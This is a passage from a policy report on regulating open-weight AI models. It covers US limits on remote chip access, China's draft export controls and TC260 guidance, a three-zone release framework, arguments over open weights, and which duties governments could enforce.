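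A rule requiring a license to publish weights might also face a constitutional challenge. Some commenters to the NTIA argued that weights convey information to a computer, so publishing them is protected speech, as some American courts have found for source code. Others denied any general right to distribute weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considered the question unsettled and recommended building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way.

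Governments can also control the computing power needed to train and run models. In November 2026 BIS (2026) issued a rule to stop companies from getting around limits on chip exports by renting the same chips in third countries. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies based in Macau, China or certain other countries. The rule also applies to a data centre that already has the chips and later starts serving such customers.

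An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. GLM-5.3 can run on little more than 1% of that number. The rule could therefore make it harder for a Chinese developer to train its next model, but a criminal who rents enough chips to run the current one would go unnoticed. The rule also depends on where a company has its headquarters, and most criminals do not rent machines in the name of a Chinese company.

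Still, the rule shows that a government can make the cloud industry check its customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks who owns its customers. If the data centre will not disclose enough, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping the chips. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has legal authority for every part of the rule. BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover renting out computing power as a service, and Congress has not passed a bill that would have extended BIS's powers.

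### China's guidance and its draft export controls

China has issued voluntary guidance on open models and proposed binding controls on exporting the largest ones.

The guidance comes from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that the 2025 edition of the guidance showed growing concern about the abuse of open-source models. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale. It has separate guidelines for model developers, application builders, operators and users.

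Tse and colleagues report that TC260 wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules. They should tell users about a model's risks, which uses are forbidden, and what security responsibilities come with a download. Clear warnings can help an honest company that doesn't know what it has taken on, but they do little against a deliberate abuser. The framework itself consists of recommendations, as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) makes clear.

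The export proposal could have more effect. On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that companies may not export freely, 23 of them related to AI. ChinaTalk reports that the draft would require a licence to export the weights and other core technology of a model that meets any of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
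- it has at least 2 trillion weights;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

No published Chinese model was thought to have reached 10²⁶ operations by 20 October, but four, including Kimi K3, had more than 2 trillion weights. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the planned curbs' scope more narrowly, as covering models trained on data that China considers important for security or the economy.

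The draft exempts technology that is already public. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. The state media article *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* (Global Times) reports that the commerce ministry promised automatic licences for later open-source releases. These licences let a company go ahead with an export once it has registered it. According to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), the controls would not cover access through an API.

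If the ministry keeps that promise, the controls would work more like a register than a ban. Officials would learn about major releases in advance and could refuse the automatic licence if a model worried them. That would give China a power over publication that the American government has not clearly claimed. While the draft is under review, companies already have to register certain exports, and the form has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. This interim system did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading model, on 4 November.

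### Three risk zones

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published a voluntary framework that developers can use to decide how to release a model. It sorts models into three zones.

| Zone | Level of risk | Release option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after someone removes the refusals or retrains the model for harm | Publish the weights, with documentation and basic safety practices |
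| Yellow | Tolerable only with safeguards by the developer and the hub | Release in stages, give access to vetted researchers, approve each download, or offer an API while deciding about the weights |
| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a "red line" in an area such as biological threats | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again |

To place a model in a zone, the developer considers who might misuse it, what a capable attacker could do with it, and where people will run it. The developer then weighs these against how well society could withstand the harm. Tse and colleagues recommend stricter limits for open models than for hosted ones, because a host can reduce some of the risk with filters and bans. A hacking skill that would be tolerable in a hosted model could therefore put an open one in the yellow or red zone.

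Tse and colleagues want the amount of testing to depend on how an open model compares with the best closed ones. A model that exceeds them would need the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. A model at the same level would need standard evaluations, and one far below would need only a simplified check. The developer should repeat the relevant tests if it changes the training data, the model's tools or its release plan.

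The framework is more useful than a general promise to release models responsibly because it connects test results to a decision. Its main weakness is that it relies on a "holistic judgment" rather than a formula for combining the four considerations. Two developers could therefore test the same model and put it in different zones, and each has a commercial reason to prefer the green zone.

Society's resilience is particularly hard to judge for an open release. Tse and colleagues say that a model can be acceptable in one society and too dangerous in another, depending on how well each can defend itself. But a developer cannot publish weights only for well-defended countries, so a cautious one would have to consider hospitals and power companies in the least prepared places its model could affect.

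A model can also move into the red zone after publication, for example when someone discovers a new way to use it, and by then the developer can no longer suspend the release. The yellow zone is therefore the most important part of the scheme in practice, because it lets a developer learn more while it can still change its mind, as Z.ai did briefly with GLM-5.3.

### The dispute over open weights

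In 2026, technology companies campaigned for open weights after American officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models. The officials were responding to claims that Chinese companies had trained their models on the outputs of American ones. An article in Tech Policy Press agreed with the campaign that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but rejected the conclusion that they should be exempt from safety rules. It argued that ordinary use of open and closed models carries foreseeable risks, so developers of both should have to reduce them.

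This position answers much of the case against regulation, since a duty to test a model does not prevent anyone from publishing it. But if a model fails the test, a host can add a filter and continue, while the developer of an open model may have no adequate safeguard to add. A duty to reduce risk to an acceptable level could then amount to a ban on publishing a sufficiently dangerous model.

Opponents also argue that restrictions would not achieve their aims. One article in Just Security predicted that ending American open-weight development would not affect China's progress and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Most governments, universities and startups cannot afford to build a leading model, so they will adapt whichever they can download. Another Just Security article objected that export controls would force developers to check every recipient, which would end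 open access while doing little about misuse at home. It also warned that treating open models as a source of national power could lead to a reckless arms race, and recommended judging each model separately.

The argument about Chinese models is strong as long as China keeps publishing them, but it would weaken if Beijing held back its most capable models, as the draft controls would allow. It also applies better to general ability than to a specific danger. For example, if an American developer found that its model could help design a pandemic virus, and no public model could, withholding the weights would keep that ability from attackers at least until another developer matched it.

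The June order gave supporters of open weights a new argument. President Macron warned at a G7 summit that the United States could switch off American AI overnight and damage the economies that depend on it. An article in Lawfare reported that even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers abroad to use open models so that they could "control their fate". Any technical or legal means of recalling open weights would make them less attractive to these customers.

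Open weights are also disputed on economic grounds. One critic argued that free models would destroy the investment needed to reach the frontier. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replied that customers who still value the best models will keep paying for them, and that those who switch have decided the difference is not worth the price. This is a reasonable answer about competition, but it does not address misuse, because the price customers are willing to pay doesn't include the harm to a fraud victim.

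Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk. That balance depends on the model and what it is compared with. A small open model that helps a hospital translate documents adds little danger, while the first public model with a new ability to attack networks could add a great deal. The evidence better supports strict duties for releases like the second than one rule for all open models.

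### Which duties could a government enforce?

A duty is easiest to enforce against a known company that wants to keep doing business where the duty applies. The European Commission can fine a developer that sells AI services in Europe. It has much less influence over a foreign laboratory that earns nothing there, and none over an anonymous account.

Mirrors in other countries create a similar problem, because if a European hub removed a model, people could still download it from a hub elsewhere or over BitTorrent. European banks and hospitals would probably stop using the model because they follow the law, but a criminal would use another site. According to a second article in Tech Policy Press, broad export controls could also make it harder to see where models are going, as people move to places with looser rules.

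A removal order can still be worthwhile if hubs in several countries act together, because most people look for models on a few popular sites. It would work best for models that are clearly illegal in all those countries, such as ones built to make sexual images of children. Governments that disagree about what is dangerous are unlikely to order the removal of the same hacking model.

Hubs could deal with anonymous uploads by requiring proof of identity only from accounts above a certain number of uploads or downloads. Three accounts made most of the compressed copies in 10a Labs' study, so this check would cover much of the supply. Uploaders could avoid the check by spreading their models over many accounts. Some researchers would also lose the ability to publish anonymously, which may matter in countries where their work could get them into trouble.

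Compliance costs burden small developers more, because a safety evaluation takes about as much work for a company with 20 employees as for one with 20,000. Size thresholds exempt most small developers. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations exempts a university that trains a modest model, and California's law reserves its main duties for large companies. But these thresholds also exempt the small image models behind much of the abuse, so governments need separate rules for that harm, such as a ban on making or sharing abusive images that applies regardless of the model's size.

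Someone also has to pay for monitoring for as long as people use a model, and they may use it for years after the developer stops earning money from it. The NTIA expected its approach to require significant government investment because AI affects so many areas. It also warned that monitoring could burden small companies and force them to disclose confidential information.

One person would need roughly half a year to review the alerts in the earlier example of 10 million sessions. An inference provider that pays for this review has higher costs than a competitor that ignores abuse, and most of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers, so voluntary monitoring is likely to fall short. A legal duty on all providers above a certain size would remove the competitor's advantage, but only in the countries that adopt it.

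Public money makes more sense for work that no single company can do, such as testing new open models, searching hubs for dangerous derivatives and warning users about flaws. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute already do some testing. One institute's warning can help users everywhere, so governments could share the cost, but each could leave the others to pay.
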